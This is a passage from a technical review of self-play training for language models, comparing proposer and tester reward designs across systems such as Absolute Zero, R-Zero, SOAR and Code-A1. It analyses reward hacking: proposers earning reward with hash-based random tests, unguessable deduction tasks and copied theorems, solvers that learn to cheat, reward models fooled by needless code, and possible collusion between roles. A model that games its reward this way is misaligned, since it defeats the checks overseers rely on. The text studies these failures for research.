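Wang and colleagues argue that a single model in both roles would collude if the tester could read the program, because the coder's reward for passing would make up for the tester's penalty for weak tests. They didn't test this, since their single-model baseline hides the program from the tester. GRPO also compares tests with other tests, so a weak test doesn't directly receive credit for the coder's success, though collusion remains possible in a shared network.

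Giving the tester access to the program seems to have mattered more than using two models. Without that access for the 1.5B tester, Code-A1's score fell from 56.95 to 55.00, slightly below the single model's 55.88.

This seems to conflict with Konstantinou and colleagues' finding that seeing faulty code leads to worse tests. The reference solution may explain the difference. Seeing a program can help a tester find inputs that expose its bugs but mislead the tester about the expected outputs, which Code-A1 corrects using the reference solution. Code-A1's prompt also tells the tester that the code is buggy.

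The coder may not need a tester that trains alongside it, either. A new 1.5B coder trained on a fixed set of tests from the finished Code-A1 tester scored 56.75, only 0.2 points below the full system.

### Cooperative and adversarial rewards

| System | Outside information about correctness | What a test is rewarded for |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | Supplied tests | Accepting correct programs and rejecting wrong ones |
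| Sol-Ver | None | Agreeing with a program |
| ZeroCoder | None, or ten labelled problems | Agreeing with the chosen programs and catching mutants |
| Code-A1 | Reference solutions | Being valid and making programs fail |

A cooperative reward encourages tests that are too easy, while an adversarial one encourages tests that are too hard or wrong. Each therefore needs something to offset this, such as ZeroCoder's mutants or Code-A1's validity score. CURE is neither purely cooperative nor purely adversarial, because it rewards the tester for tests that correct programs pass and wrong programs fail.

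No published comparison shows whether cooperative or opposed rewards work better. Code-A1's single-model baseline also uses opposed rewards, so it doesn't represent the cooperative approach. Code-A1 reports that its 7B model outscores CURE's 14B model by 70.72 to 68.05. But the 7B model already scored 68.35 before Code-A1's training, and the paper acknowledges that the different starting models confound the comparison. On the combined score for tests, CURE's 4B model outscores Code-A1's 7B model by 21.30 to 19.74.

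The adversarial approach can aim tests at a particular program's weaknesses, but it depends more heavily on a trusted reference solution. Without one, the tester could make any program fail by giving the wrong expected output. Wang and colleagues suggest that agreement among several programs might eventually replace the reference. Such agreement would catch arbitrary wrong outputs, but not a mistake that most of the programs share.

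## Rewarding the proposer for the right difficulty

Like an adversarial tester, a proposer could win by setting impossible tasks, so many self-play systems base its difficulty reward on the solve rate *s*. Among valid tasks, the reward is lowest for those the solver always or never gets right. The systems differ in which tasks between these extremes they reward most.

### Three formulas

| System | Invalid task | s = 0 or s = 1 | s between 0 and 1 |
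|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | −1 | 0 | 1 − s |
| Self-play SWE-RL | −1 | −α | 1 − (1 + α)s |
| R-Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 − 2 × (distance of s from ½) |

Wei and colleagues set α to 0.8. R-Zero defines *s* as the share of answers that match the most common one, and subtracts the repetition penalty from the reward afterwards. The next table applies each formula to a valid task with eight attempts, although R-Zero uses ten.

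| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL | R-Zero's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.575 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

R-Zero's reward peaks at one half, where GRPO's updates are largest. The other two peak at a single success.

Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL use different reward formulas but rank valid tasks identically. Multiplying Absolute Zero's reward by 1.8 and subtracting 0.8 gives the Self-play SWE-RL reward in every row. If all the tasks were valid, a training rule that subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation would give the same result with either reward.

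Self-play SWE-RL and Absolute Zero differ mainly in how they treat invalid tasks. In Self-play SWE-RL, an invalid bug scores 0.2 less than a valid one that the solver never fixes. In Absolute Zero the gap is 1 point, which is more than the whole range of rewards for valid tasks. Absolute Zero therefore puts more weight on validity relative to difficulty than Self-play SWE-RL does.

### The reward depends on a noisy estimate

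In principle, a reward of 1 − *s* favours tasks with a solve rate just above zero. But the system estimates the solve rate from only eight attempts, so a task that the solver gets right once in a thousand attempts will almost always look impossible.

Let *p* be the true solve rate, the probability that any one attempt succeeds. Wei and colleagues show that the proposer's real target is the value of *p* that gives the highest reward on average. For eight attempts and α = 0.8, the average takes three steps to work out:

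1. Apply 1 − 1.8*s* to every outcome, including the extremes. The average of *s* is *p*, so this gives 1 − 1.8*p*.
2. Check the case of eight successes. The formula gives −0.8, which is the correct reward, so nothing changes.
3. Check the case of no successes. The formula gives 1, but the correct reward is −0.8, which is 1.8 lower. This case has probability (1 − *p*)^8, so subtract 1.8(1 − *p*)^8.

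The expected reward is therefore

R(p) = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)^8

The same steps for Absolute Zero give 1 − p − (1 − p)^8.

| True solve rate | Self-play SWE-RL | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.28 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | −0.35 | 0.25 |

For any value of α, both expressions reach their maximum where 8(1 − *p*)^7 = 1, which gives *p* ≈ 0.26. The best task for the proposer is therefore one that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

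With *n* attempts, the proposer's expected reward is highest when the solver's success rate is 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)), which is about 0.17 for 16 attempts and 0.06 for 64. Sampling more attempts gives a better estimate of difficulty but also pushes the proposer toward harder tasks.

The reward for any single task is very noisy. A task with a true solve rate of 0.05 has a 28% chance of exactly one success in eight attempts, which earns the highest possible reward. A task at the optimal solve rate of 0.26 has a 25% chance. The two differ mainly in how often all eight attempts fail, which is 66% of the time for the harder task and 9% for the optimal one. The proposer can learn to prefer the better task only by averaging over many proposals. Expected rewards are also similar for solve rates between 0.2 and 0.35, so the reward does little to steer the proposer within that range.

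### How much the difficulty reward helps

Absolute Zero scored 1.4 points lower overall when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, with mathematics falling by 2.4 points and programming by 0.4. They concluded that training the proposer helps but may not be the most important part of the system, and suggested that the two roles might interfere with each other in the shared network.

*CompassPlay* (2026), which proposes a different reward, includes a similar comparison starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The difficulty reward raised the average on three coding benchmarks from 55.0 to 56.9, but the average on five mathematics benchmarks was 47.7 with it and 48.0 without it. The solver-only figures come from a single run, so the mathematics result is best read as showing no clear difference. In these two experiments, the benefit was small and wasn't consistently in the same subject.

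Wei and colleagues tested the difficulty reward more directly. They kept training the proposer but gave it a reward of 1 for any bug that passed the consistency checks and −1 for any other. The difficulty reward had only a slight advantage, which they call largely negligible. They suggest that the proposer can't learn enough from a single noisy number about what made a bug hard. They add that tasks at the wrong difficulty waste computing time but don't harm the solver.

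Another possible explanation is that the proposer and solver share a network. Even without a difficulty reward, the proposer's parameters change as the solver trains, so its tasks can still change as the model improves. In R-Zero the two roles have separate parameters, so an untrained proposer doesn't change. Training the proposer had a larger effect there, but only for Qwen3-4B-Base, where it gave a 3.7-point advantage in the first round. The other three models that Huang and colleagues tested gained about 1.5 points or less. R-Zero's proposer also learns to avoid near-duplicate tasks, so not all of this advantage comes from better-chosen difficulty.

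The exact shape of the reward seems to matter little too. Chae and colleagues replaced Absolute Zero's reward with one that peaks at a solve rate of one half, as R-Zero's does. They expected stronger updates, but final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They tested only 3B and 7B models. The drop could also be partly noise, since three runs of Absolute Zero in *CompassPlay* that differed only in random seed had standard deviations of 0.7 points in coding and 1.1 in mathematics. Chae and colleagues' experiment gives no reason to prefer a target of one half, but it doesn't show that this target is worse.

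Measuring difficulty also takes a lot of time. In one run of Absolute Zero that *CompassPlay* timed, computing the proposer's reward took 72 of the 163 seconds in each training step, mostly because the solver had to attempt every new task several times. A system that dropped the difficulty reward could use much of that time for more training. The solver-only run still made these extra attempts, so the comparison doesn't show how well that would work.

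The choice of reward may matter less than other parts of the design. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) attributes stable training to the gate that decides which tasks enter the training pool, not to the choice of reward. A more detailed reward may also help. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains models on optimisation problems, which ask for the best solution under given constraints. The proposer's reward is the product of scores for validity, correctness and structure. The structure score depends on recent problems that the solver found moderately hard, so it reflects what those problems look like as well as how often the solver succeeds. This reward gave better results than one based on the solve rate.

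### A hard task may teach nothing

A solve rate measures how often the solver succeeds, but not why it fails or whether practice would help. Suppose the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts on each of two tasks. One asks for the sum of forty numbers, and the failed attempts use the right method but contain slips. The other needs the chain rule from calculus, and the failed attempts don't use it. Both tasks earn 0.75 under Absolute Zero's formula, although practice on the second is more likely to help with other calculus problems. The proposer would even earn about 0.5 for the coin toss described earlier, which teaches the solver nothing.

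Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as a measure of how much the model should improve by training on a task. But the formula measures only difficulty, so it reflects improvement only to the extent that moderately hard tasks are also useful for training. A more direct method is to train the solver on the tasks and test whether it improves.

### Rewarding measured progress

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) describe a system called SOAR in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. They start with competition mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes little progress on these problems because almost every attempt fails. The proposer writes easier problems to prepare the solver for the hard ones, but it never sees the hard ones.

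In each step, the proposer writes four sets of 64 questions with answers. For each set, the system:

1. trains a copy of the solver on the set for ten updates;
2. tests that copy on 64 of the hard problems;
3. repeats the training and testing three more times and averages the results;
4. gives every question in the set a reward equal to the average gain in accuracy.

The reward for a set X is

R(X) = accuracy after training on X − accuracy before

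The system then updates the proposer and discards the trained copies, unless the average reward over the last three steps exceeds 0.01. In that case, it keeps one of the improved solvers as the new starting point, so the proposer must find questions that help this better solver. One extra correct answer out of 64 adds about 0.016 to the reward, so the threshold is less than one additional problem. The repeated training runs are needed to reduce noise when differences are this small.

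Sundaram and colleagues compared this proposer with one trained on Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. For each proposer, they trained new solvers on 128 of its questions together with the hard problems. The table shows the percentage of unseen hard problems that the solvers got right at least once in 32 attempts. MATH and HARP are collections of competition problems.

| Training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
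| None | 7.5 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| With questions from the difficulty-reward proposer | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| With questions from the progress-reward proposer | 19.1 | 11.2 |
| With 128 existing MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 |

(The untrained model scores above zero because new random attempts occasionally succeed.)

The progress reward did better on both collections. Extra computing alone doesn't explain the gain, because training on only the hard MATH problems, with four times as many attempts per problem, reached just 12.4. On a third collection, OlympiadBench, however, the progress reward beat the difficulty reward only after training on HARP, by 11.1 to 9.1. After training on MATH, it scored 9.0.

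Much of the progress reward's advantage was in reliability. Of the three proposers trained on the difficulty reward, some wrote very effective questions, but one wrote questions that produced little or no progress on any of the collections. The MATH results for the difficulty reward therefore had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, compared with 3.7 for the progress reward. Three proposers are too few to estimate how often such failures happen.

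The difficulty reward also made the questions much more alike. The effective number of distinct ideas in 128 questions was 34.9 for the untrained proposer, 32.0 and 34.7 for the progress-reward proposers, and 10.8 for the difficulty-reward proposers. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that the difficulty-reward proposers answered 55.5% of their own questions correctly, compared with 36.5% for the progress-reward proposers. One likely reason is that a question earns no difficulty reward if none of the solver's attempts match the proposer's answer, which discourages many wrong answers. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that varied, well-posed questions matter more than correct answers for a solver that is stuck.

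This comparison probably understates how well the difficulty reward works in practice. To match SOAR, it gave all 64 questions in a set the set's average difficulty reward, so the reward didn't distinguish between good and bad questions within a set. Absolute Zero rewards each task separately and prompts for variety, and R-Zero penalises repetition, but the comparison included none of these features. Still, the proposers trained on the progress reward also lacked them and kept most of their variety.

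### The cost of measuring progress

Each SOAR step requires 16 short training runs, one for each repeat of each set. A full run used 32 H100 or H200 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, for a model with only 3 billion parameters. The method also needs hard problems with known answers. Using suitable easier problems that already exist takes much less compute and, in these tests, worked slightly better, so SOAR is more useful when none are available.

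*CompassPlay* estimates progress without training extra copies of the solver. It uses gradients, which describe how training on a particular solution would change the model's parameters. If the gradient for a proposed task points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for some target problems, a small training step on the task should also improve the model on those problems. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

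reward = cos(gradient for the proposed task, gradient for the target problems)

It is 1 if the directions match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The method still filters tasks by solve rate, keeping only those with a mix of successes and failures.

For self-play on Absolute Zero's coding tasks, the target was a fixed set of 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, which the proposer never saw. Across three runs, the coding average was 58.4 with the new reward and 56.9 with the difficulty reward, and the mathematics average was 50.4 with the new reward and 47.7 with the difficulty reward. The coding gain is more convincing, because the mathematics scores with the new reward had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The new reward also had an advantage, because it used human-written solutions and the difficulty reward didn't.

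The new reward needs much less compute than SOAR but more than the difficulty reward. A run of 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. With 60 GPU-hours each, the two methods scored almost the same. With 69 each, the new reward led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. A version of SOAR on the same system used 109 GPU-hours for only 20 steps and scored below the untrained model in both subjects. This was a single run that departed from the original recipe in five ways, so it is better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than of how accurate it is.

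Rewards for estimated progress can also go wrong. In a second experiment, with proofs in Lean, the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the target was the gradient for that proof. The easiest way to match the gradient was to copy the theorem. By step 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed.

Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the new theorem differed from the old one almost eliminated the copying. The revised method needed 93 steps to solve as many theorems as the difficulty reward did in 150, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours. But progress was slow by then, so a small lead in theorems solved meant a large saving in time. After 150 steps, the revised method had solved 2,031 of the 3,323 target theorems, and the difficulty reward had solved 2,010. Each method was run only once.

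## How a proposer can earn reward with useless tasks

Degenerate tasks earn the proposer reward, but the solver learns nothing useful from them. The renamed theorems in *CompassPlay* are examples. A difficulty reward discourages some kinds of degenerate task and encourages others.

| What is wrong with the task | Example | Under a difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| It is trivial | A one-line bug that every attempt fixes | Earns nothing or a penalty |
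| It is unsolvable | A question that leaves out a number the solver needs | Earns nothing or a penalty |
| Success depends on chance | Predicting a coin toss | Can earn close to the maximum |
| It repeats earlier tasks | The same problem with new numbers | Earns as much as a new task of equal difficulty |
| It is complicated for no reason | A theorem padded with irrelevant "or" clauses | Earns more as the padding makes it harder, as long as some attempts succeed |

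A solve rate doesn't show why attempts fail, so failures caused by chance or clutter can be mistaken for real difficulty. Ambiguity has much the same effect as chance, since a solver that understands a program may still fail half the time if the program's output has two reasonable readings. The reward also doesn't detect repetition, because it scores each task separately.

Bailey and colleagues report that proposers in theorem proving drift toward artificially complex problems over long training runs. Chen and Li describe the same tendency in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026). They also prove that self-play can expand the set of proved theorems exponentially if the proposer moves at random between related theorems in a well-connected network. But a random walk doesn't maximise a reward, so this result offers little reassurance about proposers that do.

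### The argument that a capable proposer can always win

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable proposer could earn the highest possible reward while the solver learned nothing useful. The argument has four steps:

1. The proposer's expected reward depends on a valid task's true solve rate and is highest at one particular value.
2. The proposer can write tasks with that solve rate however much the solver has learned.
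3. Training leads the proposer to write such tasks.
4. The solver stops learning anything useful, so self-play stops making progress.

The first step holds. With eight attempts per task, their reward is highest at a solve rate of about 0.26, as calculated earlier. Other formulas only change the target solve rate. For a reward of s^a(1 − s)^b, where s is the solve rate, the target is roughly a/(a + b), so it is one half for s(1 − s). The second step is less obvious, and Wei and colleagues describe two ways to achieve it.

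### Making success a matter of chance

A proposer that writes its own tests can write one that ignores the solver's work and passes 26% of attempts at random. If about two attempts in eight pass, GRPO reinforces those two and discourages the other six, even though the six may be no worse, so the updates are pure noise.

Even if the test must give the same result every time, the proposer can still earn reward with a useless task. It can base the result on a hash of the submitted code, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. If the original code has to pass, the test can include an exception for it.

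However, the hash version works only if the eight attempts differ, since identical submissions all pass or all fail. If the solver could run the test, it could keep changing a comment until its code passed, which would take about four tries on average. The solve rate would then approach 1 and the proposer would lose its reward, but the solver would have learned only to cheat.

Fixed tests don't remove the danger either. Wei and colleagues suggest that the proposer could make the program itself fail at random, then obfuscate the whole codebase so that the solver couldn't find the change. The solver would then do best to leave the code unchanged.

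Self-play SWE-RL limits this freedom by requiring test files from the original repository. But the proposer still writes the script that runs the tests and the parser that reads the results, and either could in principle contain a hash rule.

In Absolute Zero, the proposer has no control over the check, and its programs must be deterministic. It could still write a deduction task like this one:

```python
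def f(x):
    for _ in range(1000000):
        x = (x * x + 1) % 1000000007
    return x % 4
```

The program returns the same answer every time it runs, so it passes all three validity checks. A solver that has to work in text can't follow a million steps, but it can guess 0, 1, 2 or 3 and be right about a quarter of the time. If its guesses vary, the proposer's expected reward is 0.65, almost exactly the maximum expected reward. A determinism rule excludes random programs, but it still allows tasks whose answers the solver can only guess.

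### Turning one dial of difficulty

In the other strategy, which Wei and colleagues call tunnel vision, the proposer keeps setting one type of task and adjusts a single feature to keep it difficult. Their example is long multiplication, where the feature is the length of the numbers. This strategy doesn't require the proposer to control the verifier.

Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² single-digit multiplications. If the solver gets each one right with probability q, and the additions cause no errors, its solve rate is q^(n²). The table uses Absolute Zero's reward to show how the proposer could respond as the solver became more accurate.

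| Solver's errors | Length the proposer chooses | Solve rate | Solve rate at the previous length | Proposer's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 steps | 12 digits | 0.24 | – | 0.65 |
| 1 in 1,000 steps | 37 digits | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 1 in 10,000 steps | 116 digits | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

Each time the solver becomes ten times more accurate, the proposer makes the numbers about three times longer and earns the same reward. Unlike with the random test, the solver learns something, but only to multiply more carefully. Wei and colleagues assume that the solver's accuracy eventually stops improving. The proposer then keeps earning its best reward while the solver learns nothing more.

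A solver that could run Python would multiply numbers of any practical length correctly, so the proposer could no longer adjust difficulty by changing their length. The proposer could still hide one kind of bug under more and more obfuscation, or chain several tasks together and require every answer to be right. Two tasks with solve rates of 50% each form a chain with a solve rate of 25%. If the solver improves to 90% on each task, a chain of 13 brings the rate back to 25%.

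### Would training find these strategies?

Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally. A hash-based test has several parts that must work together, so a model is unlikely to produce one by accident. Wei and colleagues add that even a superintelligent proposer might not design such a strategy if it didn't know it was in this kind of game. Tunnel vision is more plausible because the proposer can reach it gradually, earning reward for each slightly longer multiplication.

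The solve-rate signal is weak, which also offers some protection. It made little difference in Wei and colleagues' experiment, which ran for only 150 updates. But a model can learn an easy shortcut quickly, as happened with the copied theorems in *CompassPlay*. The third step of the argument is therefore doubtful for elaborate tricks in short runs, but much more credible for narrow or repetitive tasks in long runs.

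Wei and colleagues accept the argument and conclude that self-play should stay shallow. They recommend basing tasks on large, varied collections of real code or documents and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. The proposer could still learn to pass the consistency checks and roughly judge difficulty. They also advise against using self-play to improve natural language unless the training stays grounded in human language, since two copies of a model could communicate well in a way that people wouldn't understand.

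This is a reasonable defence of their system, which did improve at repairing real software. But it is hard to reconcile with the paper's title, which presents the method as a step toward superintelligent agents. If the proposer has to stay near its starting behaviour, more self-play alone can't produce unlimited improvement.

### Why AlphaZero is a poor comparison

A proposer maximizes its reward by holding the solve rate at its target forever. It can do this without teaching the solver anything, so it may become less useful as it gets closer to this optimum. In Go, by contrast, the best strategy is to play perfectly, which is what the designers want, so more self-play brings the program closer to their goal.

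Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) add in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* that a proposer can keep challenging an improving solver without improving itself, unlike a Go player facing an improving opponent, by repeating a few types of question that cause errors or disagreement. They tested this by giving both models mathematics benchmarks after five rounds of R-Zero. The 4B solver's average score had risen from 30.1 to 38.3, but the proposer's had reached only 32.8.

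### Questions that differ only on the surface

R-Zero penalises similar wording within a batch of questions. Li and colleagues found that this penalty fell during training even as the questions became more repetitive, a pattern they call "diversity illusion". The proposer could return to questions from earlier rounds, and it could write questions that looked different but needed the same method. For example, it asked for the smallest positive integer *n* such that:

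- *n* is divisible by 3, *n* + 1 by 4 and *n* + 2 by 5;
- *n* is divisible by 5, *n* + 1 by 7 and *n* + 2 by 11;
- *n* is divisible by 3, *n* + 1 by 5 and *n* + 2 by 7.

The three questions have different answers (3, 20 and 54) but test the same skill. GPT-4o classed 71% of R-Zero's questions as duplicates of earlier ones at first and 84% later. Both figures are probably too high, because GPT-4o had instructions to count questions that used the same technique as duplicates and to lean toward "duplicate" when unsure. The comparison with R-Diverse, where the share fell from 59% to 53%, is more informative.

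R-Diverse measures similarity by method. A coding model turns each question into a short Python function with the story removed and the numbers as inputs, so the three questions above produce almost the same function. A second model converts each function into a list of numbers, and R-Diverse compares these lists using cosine similarity. A question loses reward according to

penalty = ½ × (highest similarity to any past question − 0.5) + ½ × (average similarity to all past questions − 0.25)

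where a negative bracket counts as zero. For a question with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.35, the penalty is 0.25. The difficulty reward in this system is at most 0.5, so the penalty removes at least half of it.

The 8B model, like the 4B model, did better after five rounds with R-Diverse than with R-Zero, averaging 56.5 in mathematics against 53.1. Removing the memory of past questions, including the replay of old questions to the solver, lowered the 4B score by 3.0 points. Going back to comparing questions by their wording lowered it by 2.1. R-Diverse also kept its questions at the intended difficulty, with the current solver answering 47 to 51% of each round's sample correctly. Difficulty can therefore stay on target whether or not the tasks are varied. Because R-Diverse depends on translating questions into code, it may not work for subjects that are hard to formalise.

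*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes a similar narrowing and a related remedy. The remedy is to divide possible questions into groups by meaning and reward the proposer for covering more of the groups across rounds.

### Blocking part of the vocabulary

Dineen and colleagues restrict what the proposer can write instead of changing its reward. Their method, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random 15% or 25% of tokens (words or parts of words) in each batch, except those needed for formatting. The blocked tokens keep changing, so the proposer can't rely on the same wording.

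They tested this in a version of R-Zero that trains the solver on the proposer's own answers instead of the majority vote. Without dropout, the range of questions narrowed, mostly between the first and second rounds. The questions also became too easy. Average agreement among the 8B solver's answers rose from 0.71 to 0.92, although questions with agreement above 0.7 earn no difficulty reward. One fifth-round question was how many batches it takes to bake 60 cookies if each batch fills five trays of 12.

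Withholding reward from trivial tasks evidently doesn't always eliminate them. By the final round, only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's questions were in the rewarded difficulty range. GRPO compared questions in groups of four, and at that rate about three quarters of the groups would contain no question that earned difficulty reward, so little would push the proposer back toward harder questions.

The table shows the solvers' average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, over three runs.

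| Model | Untrained | No dropout | 15% blocked | 25% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.1 | 38.3 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.9 | 39.4 | 41.1 | 43.8 |

Blocking 25% of the vocabulary helped the larger 8B model but hurt the smaller one. About 70% of the 8B model's 4.4-point gain came from two small sets of competition problems, and it scored slightly lower on the larger MATH500 test than it did without blocking.

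A further test gives better evidence that the questions themselves had improved. Dineen and colleagues kept only the final-round questions whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, then trained new 4B models on them. The model trained on questions written with dropout averaged 41.3, compared with 38.2 for the model trained on questions written without it.

Dropout about doubled the number of usable questions with correct answers, but it did not make the proposer's answers more accurate. In the final round, GPT-4.1-mini judged the answer correct for 163 of the 510 usable questions written without dropout (32%) and 325 of the 1,408 written with it (23%).

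Variety alone also doesn't make tasks useful. *CompassPlay* tested a reward based only on how much a new theorem differed from the one in the prompt. This reward eliminated copying, but the solver proved an average of 7.9 fewer target theorems than with the difficulty reward. Combining novelty with gradient alignment gave 13.6 more. These differences are small, given thousands of targets, and come from single runs, but they suggest that a proposer can satisfy a novelty reward with tasks that are different but not useful.

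### Rewarding quality as well as difficulty

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a purely competitive game. A reward model scores the solver's responses to open-ended instructions, and the proposer earns more when the average score is lower. This reward doesn't discourage impossible tasks. After 500 iterations, the proposer asked an ordinary question about Montessori classrooms, but after 1,500 it asked for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters.

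In some runs, self-play degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code was no help. The reward model gave those answers high scores, so the verifier failed as well as the proposer. A KL penalty helped keep the proposer from writing meaningless text but didn't prevent every failure.

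The researchers therefore had the original model give a quality score from 0 to 7, which they added to both roles' rewards. Two of the seven points are for a clear task and five are for a good response. The score discourages confusing tasks directly and impossible ones indirectly, because no response can fully answer an impossible task. Because both roles receive this score, their interests are no longer completely opposed.

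They tested self-play with and without the quality score on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using GPT-4o to compare the trained model's responses with the original model's. The original model would win about a third of comparisons against itself, because some are ties. After self-play, it won 40.1% without the quality score and 40.6% with it, a negligible difference. They also applied self-play to a model already trained on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions. That model won 40.9% before self-play, 40.0% after self-play without the quality score, and 43.1% after self-play with it.

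Kuba and colleagues say the quality score lets training continue "effectively, indefinitely", but their published examples stop at 1,500 iterations. The final model also did worse on a set of typical chatbot requests, probably because the proposer had come to favour structured tasks.

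## Filters and outside material that keep tasks sound

A gate keeps bad tasks out of training by rejecting them before the solver trains on them, while a penalty in the proposer's reward only discourages them. Absolute Zero's validity checks and Self-play SWE-RL's consistency checks on bugs are gates. Grounding works earlier, changing which tasks the proposer writes by giving it something from outside the model to start from, such as a document or an unsolved problem.

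### Removing the gate

Pu and colleagues tested how much a gate matters by removing it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Absolute Zero's deduction task, in which the model predicts a Python program's output. Their gate keeps two of Absolute Zero's checks, that a program runs and that it gives the same output twice. Without the gate, every proposal the system can parse enters the training pool, including programs that crash.

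They also varied how the solver and proposer were rewarded. The solver earned reward either for matching the interpreter's output or for agreeing with its other attempts. Under the agreement reward, an answer shared by 12 of 16 attempts earned 12/16. The proposer earned more when the solver did worse, measured against either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer had predicted.

The researchers repeated the experiment in a small language they created, with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(ADD(x, 2), y) gives 6 when x is 4 and y is 1. Every valid expression gives exactly one whole number, and the language was not in the model's pretraining data. The table shows accuracy on held-out problems for the seven combinations they ran.

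| Gate | Proposer scored against | Solver rewarded for | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Matching the interpreter | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own prediction | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Interpreter | Matching the interpreter | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own prediction | Matching the interpreter | 0.006 | 0.58 |
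| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Its own prediction | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Untrained model | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |

In Python, every run with the gate learned, and every run without it fell below 1%. In the small language, removing the gate caused a collapse only when the solver was rewarded for agreement. Solvers rewarded for the true answer stayed near their starting accuracy. The gains with the gate were also modest there. Each run had 150 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04.

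### Two routes to collapse

As with majority voting, a solver rewarded for agreement can settle on one answer whether or not it is right. Without the gate, the Python solvers reached this state within about 200 steps, with agreement close to 100% and accuracy close to zero. Every advantage is then zero, so the reward gives the solver no signal to change. Bad tasks don't correct this, because attempts at an ambiguous program can agree as easily as attempts at a sound one. The same collapse occurred in the small language, so it doesn't depend on Python.

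A solver rewarded for the true answer fails differently without the gate, because the pool fills with programs that have no stable output. For example, `list({"red", "blue"})` can return the two words in either order, depending on a random setting Python chooses at start-up, so a solver that reasons correctly may still earn nothing. The small language can't express such programs, which explains why these solvers didn't collapse there.

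This second explanation seems incomplete. Unreliable rewards would stop a model from improving, but it is less clear why they would lower its accuracy from 14% to below 1%. Training probably also taught the model some harmful habit that Pu and colleagues don't identify.

### The Grounded Proposer Paradox

Without the gate, and with a solver rewarded for agreement, the Python run collapsed faster when the proposer was scored against the interpreter than when it relied on its own predictions. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, since checking the proposer against the truth ought to make self-play safer. They suggest that a truth-checked proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, so the solver's attempts converge more easily. With the gate on, the run with the same pair of rewards reached 0.67.

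The proposer's reward may also contribute. As printed, it is 1 minus the solver's accuracy, even for tasks the solver never gets right. So if accuracy is measured against the true answers, the proposer earns the highest possible reward when the solver gives the same wrong answer every time.

The evidence for the paradox is weak. Both Python runs ended near zero and differed only in how fast they got there. In the small language, the run with the truth-checked proposer ended with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

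### A gate that leaks

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the failed programs, the leak rate, into the pool. They used the agreement reward and a proposer that relied on its own predictions. The share of bad tasks in the pool also depends on how many proposals fail the check. If half failed, a 40% leak rate would make about 29% of the pool bad.

At a leak of 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out Python problems barely changed (0.674 to 0.668). Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak, then dropped to 0.004 at 40%. This drop did not show up in a broader average over several kinds of test, which was 0.329 at 40%, slightly above its starting value, and fell below that value only at 70%. Anyone monitoring such a run would see the earliest warning in the training gap and might see none in a broad benchmark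 average.

At 40%, the gate still accepts good programs more often than bad ones, so a theorem about noisy checks on a fixed set of tasks would not predict a collapse. Pu and colleagues think self-play is more fragile than training on fixed tasks because bad tasks also change the proposer, which then writes more of them.

They also tried keeping the gate strict for 150 steps before allowing a 5% leak. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate. Oddly, the late leak did much more damage than the same leak from the start, though variation between runs may explain some of the difference.

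Even with a strict gate, the model eventually stopped improving. It learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly until step 440 as it reused stored tasks, and then not at all. By that stage, fewer than 1% of new proposals entered the pool. Loosening the gate to 20% didn't raise that share. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the requirement that tasks match the solver's level, and they suggest periodically adding tasks from outside.

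### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

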